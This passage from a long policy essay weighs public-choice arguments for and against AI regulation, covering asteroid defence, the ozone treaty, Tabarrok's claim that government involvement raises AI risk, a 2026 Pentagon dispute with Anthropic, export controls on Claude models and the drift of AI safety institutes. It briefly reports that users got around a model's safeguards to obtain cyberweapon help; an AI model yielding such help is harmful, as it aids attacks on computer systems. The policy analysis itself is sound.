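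Their calculations exclude foreigners, and about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. A government that cared only about its own present citizens should therefore spend far more than it does. Borders and future generations, which are part of Tabarrok's explanation, may explain why governments don't spend enormous sums on existential risk, but they don't explain why the American government fails to make purchases that would benefit its own voters. Rational ignorance and invisible success explain that failure better.

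Expensive measures are more likely to require several countries to share the cost. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that has the same effect on risk but costs $1 trillion. The United States would lose by paying for it alone, since its citizens would gain only $646 billion on the cautious figures. Several countries could all benefit by splitting the cost, but each would do best if the others paid for protection it would also receive.

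### Asteroids and the ozone layer

Elected governments do spend some money on protection against rare catastrophes. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020, although no asteroid had destroyed a city in recorded history. Green notes in *Planetary Defense* that political interest rose further in many countries after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, but Congress had already acted by then.

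Congress was more willing to set the target than to fund it. By September 2024 NASA had found only about 44% of these asteroids, according to House hearing figures reported by Inside Outer Space. Mainzer told the House that NASA had missed the deadline because it lacked telescopes sensitive enough to see faint, distant asteroids (*Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, 2025). She leads NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find them. NASA cut the project's funding by more than 30% in 2022, according to the National Space Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The resulting delay moved the launch commitment from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The telescope will need 10 to 12 years after launch to complete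 the survey, so NASA will probably not meet the 2020 target until the late 2030s.

Governments can neglect protection against rare catastrophes even when the public wants it. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60% of Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while only 12% said the same about sending people to the Moon, according to The Space Review. NASA nevertheless spends far more on the Moon. Hardly anyone chooses a member of Congress because of asteroid tracking, whereas a Moon programme employs people in many districts.

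The ozone treaty is a much clearer success. CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were thinning the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The resulting skin cancers would appear decades later around the world, and each country could hope that others would pay to prevent them. Governments still agreed to cut CFC production under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. One commenter on Tabarrok's essay listed the ban on CFCs among regulations that had worked.

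Ozone depletion was an easier problem for governments to act on than AI risk. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so the danger was visible. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it roughly $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained more than $1 trillion even if no other country had acted, so it had reason to act even if others free-rode. The largest manufacturer, DuPont, also came to support international limits and could expect to sell the substitutes. Wiener's review offers two readings of the treaty: either Olson was wrong to predict that nobody would supply such shared benefits, or special interests wanted the treaty for their own profit. Both could be partly true, since the danger was real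 and DuPont could expect to profit.

### Public opinion on AI

Americans are more worried about AI in general than AI experts are, whereas Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of AI experts. A Gallup survey that year found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development.

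These polls are weaker evidence about catastrophe. People who worry about AI may be thinking of their jobs, their privacy or their children's homework. Experts who are excited about AI may also think it could be disastrous. In a 2022 survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. As with asteroids, people who want stricter rules may still choose candidates based on the cost of living.

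Politicians haven't ignored the danger. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI before any catastrophe had occurred, and members of Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models. A commenter replying to Tabarrok also pointed out that the Biden administration had chosen Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, for a senior post at its AI safety institute, which suggests that it had some concern about such risks.

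But the state laws are a weak test of the theory, because they cost voters almost nothing. Developers have to write and publish documents, and taxpayers pay for a few officials to read them. A long pause in AI development would be a harder test, since voters might have to wait years for better medicines and cheaper services in return for a reduction in risk that they couldn't see. Enforcement budgets are also a harder test. The European Union gave its AI Office strong legal powers but few staff to use them, much as Congress set NASA a target for finding asteroids years before it funded a suitable telescope.

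### The retiring farmer

Politicians' short horizons are an argument against regulation only if companies look further ahead. A commenter on *AI regulation is unsafe* objected that Tabarrok would shift responsibility for existential risk from governments that care only about their terms of office to firms that care only about the next quarter's profit.

Tabarrok replied that firms take future costs into account better than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire still has a reason to look after the soil, because exhausting it would immediately lower the price buyers would offer for the farm. A politician about to leave office lacks this incentive because he has nothing comparable to sell.

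Share prices work the same way. In theory, a company is worth the sum of its future profits, with a profit π*ₜ* in year *t* counted as π*ₜ* / (1 + *r*)*ᵗ*, where *r* is the annual return that investors require. If *r* is 7%, a $1 billion loss that is certain to occur in twenty years reduces the company's value today by about $258 million. An executive who owns shares and plans to leave next year therefore has a reason to avoid that loss, if investors can foresee it.

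However, the farmer owns his soil but not the river his fertiliser pollutes, so the price of the farm leaves out the damage downstream. Courts can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but only up to the value of what the company owns, as the Noema essay on liability pointed out.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion is the source of the 1% annual chance of a $500 billion disaster, and would have to pay victims everything it has. Halving the risk through the imaginary programme would save the public $2.5 billion a year, but it would save shareholders only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so they would refuse to spend $1 billion on it. Shareholders would gain from the programme only if the company were worth more than $200 billion, and even a company worth trillions would undervalue protection against extinction.

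Politicians have a similar limit on their losses. A president who allows a disaster may lose the next election, but that penalty is the same whether the disaster kills ten thousand people or a million. Companies probably plan further ahead than politicians for losses they will bear themselves, but Tabarrok's argument gives no reason to expect them to do better when the harm falls on everyone else.

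The same commenter thought Tabarrok's argument proved too much, because if representatives cared only about their own terms, they would sell every decision to the highest bidder and democracy would be pointless. The commenter argued that democracy works to the extent that people elect representatives who serve their interests, which extend beyond one term. That is a good reply to the claim that politicians never look ahead, but the voters Healy and Malhotra studied didn't reward politicians for doing so.

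### Avoid the state or lobby it?

Tabarrok and his opponents largely agree that politicians neglect global, long-term dangers by default. Tabarrok concludes that safety advocates shouldn't ask for more government involvement in AI. Shulman and Thornley conclude nearly the opposite. They acknowledge that politicians have little incentive to prevent global catastrophes, and that anyone who campaigns for prevention takes on much of the burden for a tiny share of the benefit. But they argue that people willing to campaign anyway can publicise the danger, win public support and put prevention on the political agenda.

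Several commenters made a related point against Tabarrok. One wrote that he had shown only that governments won't regulate AI well by default, not that campaigning for a particular rule does harm. Another cited Germany's investment in solar research in the early 2000s, whose supporters improved a flawed energy policy without having to endorse the rest of it. Tabarrok accepted that narrow campaigns might differ from his general case, but replied that they often work by spreading fear of AI, which others can then use to promote bad policies. His further claim that governments would make AI more dangerous needs evidence about what governments do once they pay attention.

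Attention can also fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named hurricane protection as their main concern. The questions weren't identical, but Healy and Malhotra took the drop as a sign that even a terrible disaster raises interest in prevention only temporarily. They found one hopeful exception in Project Impact, a late-1990s federal programme that involved local businesses and community leaders in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the president's party did 1.9 percentage points better in counties with the programme than in others, though Healy and Malhotra couldn't rule out other causes.

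Asteroid campaigners have had some success. The National Space Society and the Planetary Society jointly urged the House Appropriations Committee to fund NEO Surveyor, a telescope for finding asteroids, and in September 2022 Congress directed NASA to go ahead with it. But this was a request for a single telescope, and nobody makes money from undiscovered asteroids. AI safety advocates are asking politicians to restrain some of the world's richest companies, whose backers have set aside large sums to elect candidates who won't restrain them.

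## Could government involvement make AI more dangerous?

Politicians who pay attention to AI may decide to use it rather than restrain it. In *AI regulation is unsafe*, Tabarrok argued that government involvement would therefore tend to make AI more dangerous. If he is right, a safety law would be a mistake even if it cost nothing.

### Tabarrok's argument

Tabarrok separates misuse, in which people do harm with AI, from misalignment, in which an AI system itself acts against human interests. He thinks governments would handle both badly.

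1. Governments compete with one another by force, so they want military AI that their rivals lack. They also want AI for policing and propaganda.
2. Rules for private companies leave these ambitions untouched.
3. Organised groups that AI threatens, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, ask for limits on its civilian uses, and politicians often agree.
4. Civilian AI therefore slows down relative to the most dangerous government uses.
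5. Governments also train larger models themselves, possibly with less interest or skill in safety than companies have.

His evidence for step 3 includes the 2023 Senate hearing at which Sam Altman testified. One senator asked about royalties for local news media and another about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning about "the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

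Tabarrok admits that companies have poor incentives too, since competition may push them to move too fast. But he thinks anyone who proposes government involvement has to show that governments can reliably improve those incentives.

Step 2 shows only that regulating companies is useless against military AI, because the government would build it anyway. The rules do harm only if step 4 or step 5 is right. David Mathers, replying to the essay, argued that a government's regulation of AI companies and its spending on military AI can vary independently. It can leave OpenAI alone and still spend enormous sums on military AI, or restrict OpenAI and spend very little. Mathers added that if commercial developers do most of the basic science, rules that slow them down will also slow military AI, whatever their purpose.

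Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilian and military AI each improve by 10 points a year, and that 8 of the military's 10 points come from commercial research. A rule that halves the pace of commercial research reduces civilian progress to 5 points a year and military progress to 6. Military AI then pulls ahead of civilian AI, as Tabarrok predicts, but it improves more slowly than before. Whether the gap or the slowdown matters more depends on the danger. People defending a hospital's computers against a hostile state need civilian AI to keep up with military AI, whereas researchers still learning how to control AI systems benefit from any slowdown. The government could offset the military slowdown by spending more, but in this example it would have to triple its own contribution from 2 points to 6.

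### Nuclear weapons without nuclear power

Tabarrok cites nuclear technology as a precedent. Governments regulated it strictly, but they cracked down on civilian use while racing one another to build the most dangerous weapons in history. As a result, he writes, at least one side in every major geopolitical flashpoint has nuclear weapons, and the nuclear power industry is "worse than stagnant".

This is good evidence that a government can be strict with civilians and reckless itself, but weaker evidence that regulation adds to the danger. The United States built the atomic bomb in 1945, years before any civilian nuclear power station existed, so rules for power stations can't have started the arms race. Whether those rules were too strict is a separate question about the safety and cost of nuclear power. With AI, by contrast, companies built the leading models first and the military then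 became their customer, which supports Mathers's second point.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has another weakness. Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future*, a free-market critique of controls on AI, describes AI as more like malware than uranium, since malware is hard to contain and easy to adapt. If so, a government would struggle to keep powerful AI to itself the way it kept nuclear weapons, and restrictions on civilians might fail for the same reason.

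### A successful campaign that backfired

Safety advocates might reply that they aim to change what governments do by default. Tabarrok responds with the example of the American environmental movement of the 1970s, whose success he considers a reasonable upper limit on what AI safety lobbying could achieve. The movement's victories included the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The law did not benefit any obvious interest group, and it often hindered the government itself.

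Tabarrok says the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. He says it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. The paperwork also hurts Terraform Industries, a start-up that wants to make fuel using solar power, much more than it hurts Shell. Politicians kept the procedure that campaigners had won, established industries obtained exemptions, and newcomers had to comply in full. Many AI safety proposals would require permits for models much as NEPA does for construction, so Tabarrok expects them to have the same results.

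One commenter, tlevin, objected that a single bad law proves little, and that Tabarrok would have to show that failures like NEPA are more common than successes such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol, or more relevant to AI. Eastern coal producers shaped the Clean Air Act to their own advantage in 1977, as described earlier, but a law can partly serve special interests and still do a great deal of good. Tlevin also pointed out that other people will push for bad AI rules whether or not safety advocates take part.

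Tabarrok argues that NEPA's main fault is delaying projects that would help the environment. But many safety advocates want to delay frontier AI, so a slow permit system could still serve their purpose if it applied to everyone. A system with exemptions like NEPA's would be dangerous if they went to the largest developers or the armed forces.

### Four stories about a safety agency

In *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn used short stories to imagine other ways regulation could backfire. The stories illustrate patterns rather than predict events, and some could not happen together.

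- An engineer fears that a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has explored. Her manager makes her work instead on its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos, because the safety agency won't approve the model until she fixes that. Everyone involved knows that the agency's rules are out of date.
- A small group needs computing power for a harmless study of how models work internally. The agency keeps refusing, although it approves huge training runs by leading AI labs and arms companies, which know the officials and find that the forms suit them.
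- After a frightening film, the United States shuts down its AI labs. Researchers move abroad, and within four years AI is just as advanced but in countries that care less about safety.
- A licensing law for large models puts an end to useful open-source AI. Three companies grow until they make more than half of America's manufactured goods and dictate policy to the government.

The lesson of the engineer's story depends on what the company would have done without the agency. Her manager's boss was already impatient to release the model, so commercial pressure might have ended her investigation anyway. A company with no safety staff would have no safety work for an agency to interrupt.

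Another post from 2023, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, predicted that companies would present a much more capable model as a minor update to avoid recertifying it, and compared this with Boeing's 737 MAX. One reader said the best counter-argument they had heard was that even badly designed regulation slows progress. That is true in the engineer's story, where the rules delay the model's release, but not in the case of the small research group, where the agency slows only the safety work.

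### Ngo's two fears

In the comments on *AI regulation is unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo named two ways very strict regulation could cause an existential catastrophe. It might lead to totalitarianism, or governments might take over AI development and be worse than companies at alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

Ngo thought these fears would divide people who had so far been allies. If strict government control would leave a 15% chance of catastrophe, counting permanent despotism as one, then someone who puts the chance at 80% without control should welcome it, while someone who puts it at 10% should oppose it because control would make catastrophe more likely. Both take the danger very seriously, and they may agree about everything the government would do.

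Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that advocates know regulation often goes badly but expect things to go worse without it. He compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die otherwise. He also asked Ngo which seriously proposed regulations carried these risks.

The fear about alignment is hard to test because no government has built a frontier model. One commenter used step 2 of Tabarrok's argument against its conclusion, asking how a lack of regulation would stop governments from working on AI. Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, wrote that many capable people there took both misuse and misalignment seriously. But he couldn't fully explain how this had come about, and he called it "contingent and precious". A different government might not keep such people or listen to them.

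The fear of despotism is that AI could replace the people a ruler depends on. A ruler who wants to watch and threaten a whole population has always needed soldiers, police officers and informers, any of whom may refuse or change sides. AI systems that read everyone's messages and control weapons could do much of that work, and the ruler would not have to persuade them. One commenter mentioned a claim that the Soviet Union would have survived with the computers of 2020. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has arguably lived under totalitarianism, thought this was pure speculation with regard to economic planning, since even China still relies on markets. But Dai agreed that AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) makes totalitarianism more likely.

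Dai drew the opposite conclusion to Ngo's, and supported a pause partly to allow time to prevent this. Another commenter replied that any pause would stop small developers while the most powerful institutions carried on out of public view. Kokotajlo shared part of this worry. He thought the rules politicians were then considering, based on testing models and reducing the risks found, could easily end up sparing the large companies that most needed to stop. He left OpenAI partly because he was disillusioned about this.

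Kokotajlo's minimum proposal was to require developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. Developers would also have to publish why they believe a system has the goals they intended. His maximum proposal was to allow AGI research only in a single United Nations project, where many countries could watch the work and vote on each major training run. This would prevent secrecy but put all the power in one place, so protection against despotism would depend on the member states continuing to disagree. The reporting duty is safer in that respect, but a government could exempt its own classified models. A report on what a model can do also wouldn't reveal how the police or the army were using it.

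### The dispute with the Department of War

In 2026 the American government tried to force Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its AI model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The usage policy allowed them to do things such as analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

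In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not cover. In a January 2026 essay, he had warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and called for firm limits on democratic governments too.

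Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026 to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

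The courts disagreed about this. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the judges also thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Department considered necessary. In October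 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree.

The dispute supports the first step of Tabarrok's argument. The armed forces wanted as few limits as possible, and the government tried to punish a company that kept some. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argued that officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war and that a company should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a reasonable view about who should decide, but it does little to reassure someone who fears what elected officials may do with AI.

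Anthropic's refusal was also weak protection against despotism. The limits existed only in its contracts, and the company could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Department used Claude. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If one company declines to help with mass surveillance, the government can buy from another. A law that forbade the government to use AI for mass surveillance would apply whichever supplier it chose. Like NEPA in its original form, such a law would restrict the government itself, and people who share Ngo's first fear have reason to want this kind of AI regulation.

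### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The second test came on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

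*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explained that the two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and obtain help with a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. If Anthropic was right, the order did almost nothing for safety, because an attacker could have switched to a competitor's model.

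Some of the effects resembled 1a3orn's stories. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the model itself might keep away some of the researchers needed to fix it, much as the fictional agency hindered safety work. The think tank CEPA wrote that the shutdown had hurt people defending computer systems while Chinese competitors gained ground. According to an article in Lawfare, a leading Japanese lab advertised its new model as free from the risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". These are early signs of the third story, in which AI development moves abroad. But advertisements don't prove that any research moved, and losing two models for eighteen days was a much smaller shock than closing every American lab would be.

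The episode fits Tabarrok's argument less well than the military dispute. The government did restrict a civilian product, but its stated aim was to prevent cyberattacks, which safety advocates also want to prevent, and the government soon backed down.

### Where the powers came from

The government did not get any of these powers from an AI safety law.

| Power | Existing law | What happened in 2026 |
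|---|---|---|
| Exclude a risky supplier from defence work | Section 3252 of Title 10, a military procurement law | Hegseth used it, and Judge Lin struck down the designation in August |
| Exclude a risky supplier, under separate rules | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) | Hegseth used it, and the appeals court upheld the designation in September |
| Compel a company to supply the government | Defense Production Act (1950) | Hegseth threatened to use it |
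| Require a licence for exports | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Commerce used it on June 12 and lifted the restrictions on June 30 |

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from all countries. Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and someone who sends Claude a question never receives the model.

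Safety advocates can therefore say that the government intervened in AI even without a safety law. Ten days before the order, the White House chose a voluntary system for reviewing new models and ruled out compulsory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials use such blunt tools because they have no standard way to evaluate a model and no proportionate remedy when they find a problem. Rozenshtein and Anthropic wanted Congress to set out a proper process in law.

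The objectors can reply that a new law would add to the government's powers. As Mathers said, regulating companies and building military AI are separate choices in principle, but the same administration makes both and can use one to get its way on the other. If officials had been able to license models in February 2026, they could have threatened to withhold Anthropic's next licence unless it accepted all lawful military uses. Refusing would have been much harder, because the company could have lost its whole business rather than only its contracts with the government and defence contractors.

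A safety law could reduce that danger by requiring published evidence and a judge's approval before officials block a model. But those protections would apply only to the power created by the new law. Unless Congress also narrowed the older laws, an administration that found the new procedure too slow could bypass it by sending another export letter.

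## Do safety agencies outgrow the purpose they were created for?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to control access to a chatbot, something Congress did not have in mind when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Critics of AI regulation expect a new safety agency to undergo similar mission creep, the spread of an agency's work beyond its original purpose. Public choice offers two explanations, one based on what officials want and the other on what happens after a crisis.

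### The official who wants a larger budget

William Niskanen, an economist and former Pentagon analyst, set out the first explanation in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). The head of a government bureau can't keep its profits, but the head's salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage tend to grow with its budget. Niskanen therefore assumed that bureau heads try to make their budgets as large as possible. He also assumed that only the bureau knows its true costs, and that it offers the legislature a single package of work and money to accept or reject.

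Suppose an agency tests AI models. Let the value of *Q* tests to the legislature be *aQ* − *bQ*², so that each extra test is worth less than the last, and let their cost be *cQ* + *dQ*². The gap between value and cost is widest at

*Q* = (*a* − *c*) / 2(*b* + *d*)

But the legislature will accept any package worth at least what it costs, so the bureau can push on until the gap disappears, at

*Q* = (*a* − *c*) / (*b* + *d*)

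The bureau carries out exactly twice the best number of tests. With *a* = 100, *c* = 20, and *b* and *d* both 1, in thousands of dollars, the best number is 20 tests, which are worth $1.6 million and cost $800,000. The bureau carries out 40, which are worth $2.4 million and cost $2.4 million, so the public gains nothing from having the agency, even if every test is competent.

Niskanen's result depends heavily on the bureau making the legislature a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A legislature that can audit the bureau, or ask for prices at several levels of output, will do better. Niskanen later revised the theory, arguing that officials care most about the slack in a budget, the money left over after necessary costs. The evidence on motives is also weak. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap found in 1989 that American federal employees gained little in salary when their agencies grew. The political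 scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often value autonomy more than size, and turn down tasks that might embarrass them. J. Edgar Hoover, for instance, kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for decades.

### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs put more weight on events. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argued that American government grew mainly through wars and depressions, and never shrank back fully afterwards. He called this the ratchet effect and divided it into five stages, which the railways went through in the First World War:

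1. Before the crisis, private companies ran the railways, and the Interstate Commerce Commission regulated their rates.
2. Government expanded. In December 1917, with freight traffic jammed, President Wilson took control of the railways.
3. The new powers matured, and a federal Railroad Administration ran the network through the rest of the war.
4. Government retreated. The owners got their railways back in March 1920.
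5. A new normality began, in which the Commission had powers it had lacked before the war, such as setting minimum rates and deciding whether a company could build a new line.

Higgs thought government does not shrink all the way back after a war partly because people who benefit from a wartime programme defend it, but mostly because the experience changes what the public will accept. Even a programme that closes can serve as a model for a later one. Congress let the War Finance Corporation of 1918 wind down by the end of the 1920s, then copied much of it in 1932 for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which lent to banks and railways during the Depression.

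### Does government stay larger?

Federal spending is the easiest thing to check. The table shows it as a share of the economy, using data from the US Office of Management and Budget's historical tables.

| Crisis | Before | Peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 10% (1940) | 43% (1944) | 11% (1948) |
| Financial crisis | 19% (2007) | 24% (2009) | 20% (2014) |
| COVID-19 | 21% (2019) | 31% (2020) | 23% (2024) |

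The ratchet in these figures is small, because spending fell almost all the way back after 1945. But the result depends heavily on the starting year. Spending was only about 3% of the economy in 1930, so treating the Depression and the war as one long crisis gives a very large ratchet. Spending may also have risen for reasons unrelated to any crisis, such as an ageing population.

Statistical studies try to separate lasting jumps from a trend of that kind. Karen Rasler and William Thompson (1985) examined long records of spending and taxation in Britain, the United States, France and Japan, and found that the largest wars, such as the two world wars, tended to raise both permanently, while smaller wars mostly didn't. Zvi Hercowitz and Michel Strawczynski (2004) studied rich countries between 1975 and 1998, and found that government's share of the economy rose in recessions and fell back only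 partly in good years. Dick Durevall and Magnus Henrekson (2011) took Swedish and British data back to early industrialisation, and concluded that neither the ratchet nor the rival theory, that government grows as countries get richer, could explain the whole rise. So there is decent evidence that very large shocks have a lasting effect on the size of government, but not much evidence that every crisis does.

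But Higgs's own claim was about authority, which spending measures poorly. The Commission's new power over railway lines in 1920 cost taxpayers very little. An AI licensing office with 200 staff would be a tiny part of the federal budget but could decide which models 330 million people may use.

### Homeland Security

The US Department of Homeland Security is a better place to look for gradual growth in an agency's authority. Congress created it in November 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and made preventing terrorism its primary mission. It brought together 22 existing agencies, which had about 180,000 employees in total. Twenty years later it had roughly 260,000.

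Much of the Department of Homeland Security's breadth came from the agencies it absorbed, not from mission creep. The Coast Guard was already rescuing sailors, and the disaster agency FEMA was already dealing with floods, before either joined. Other tasks were added later. The department took on the protection of election systems in 2017, and Congress set up a cybersecurity agency inside it in 2018. In April 2022 the department announced a Disinformation Governance Board, which it abolished that August after furious opposition.

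The best-documented drift is in the fusion centres, offices that the department funded so that local police and federal officials could share intelligence about terrorism. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee reviewed 13 months of their reporting. Of 386 unclassified reports the department had published, only 94 had any connection with possible terrorism. Many of the others were about drugs, cash or people crossing the border illegally. The department couldn't say what it had spent on the centres, and its estimates ran from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Department officials disputed the findings and called them out of date. This kind of drift can happen without greedy officials, because terrorist plots are rare, drug arrests are common, and the offices still have to produce reports.

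An AI safety agency could easily end up in the same position, as the imaginary Californian agency did when it took up the teachers' union's complaint.

### Two AI institutes, five names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The institutes' job was to test models and do research, mostly with the companies' voluntary cooperation, and neither institute could license or block a model.

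| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025), then Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Latest funding decision | An additional £120 million, announced in October 2026 | A House committee backed $20 million a year in June 2026 |

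The British institute began as a taskforce under a Conservative government, continued under Labour from 2024, and had grown to more than 100 technical staff by 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the new money as paying for testing, research and technical standards, work the institute already did.

The remit of the UK's AI Safety Institute has narrowed in some ways and widened in others. In 2023 the government wanted it to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. When ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They also gave it a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, whose subjects included AI-made images of child abuse. That is a terrible crime but not a catastrophe in the sense safety advocates usually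 mean.

The American institute has hardly grown, but its duties changed when it was renamed in 2025. The Commerce Department told it to keep testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also to assess foreign models and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. This gave a body created as a safety institute the job of protecting the companies it tests from foreign regulators. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the latest name follows President Trump's preference for the term "super intelligence", which the whole federal government has adopted, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate.

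Leaders of the US centre for AI safety (CAISI) have had no time to expand it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The centre also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

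By November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already relayed a report that three senior staff would move there. Critics feared politicians would soften or bury the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money. Some technical work has continued. In October the company Scale AI produced a test of chemistry risks with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

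Niskanen's theory explains little of the American case. He expected officials to enlarge their agencies while legislators struggled to keep up, but here elected politicians changed the agency's purpose and the officials left. "Redirection" describes this better than "growth" or "mission creep". Redirection should still worry anyone who wants a strong safety agency, because the next government inherits whatever powers this one creates.

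### An order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is the obvious counterexample to the ratchet, because Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The order had imposed the reporting duty on developers of the largest models and given federal agencies many other tasks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the federal change of direction "a total reversal" and sees signs of a similar retreat in the European Union.

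The safety institute survived the retreat under its new names. Federal agencies also kept the chief AI officers introduced by Biden's order, because the Trump administration's April 2025 guidance still required them. Higgs would look for remnants like these, but neither restricts private companies, and the reporting duty that did is gone.

An executive order is also easier to cancel than a statute, because a president can revoke it alone, while repealing a statute takes both houses of Congress. Even the airlines' regulator, which Congress did abolish, lasted more than forty years. The order wasn't a response to a crisis either. Higgs's theory is about what follows a disaster, and AI hasn't yet caused one on the scale of a war or a depression. The revocation shows that AI rules can disappear quickly in ordinary times, but it doesn't test his prediction.

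### The bureau that enforces chip controls

Safety advocates think an AI agency is more likely to be underfunded than to outgrow its purpose. Their best example is the underfunded Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. Ball used the same example to argue against a central regulator. In April 2025 he warned that the bureau's budget might even fall. The White House budget office had just withheld $20 million, or 10.5% of that budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

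The bureau's finances have changed since then.

| Fiscal year | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
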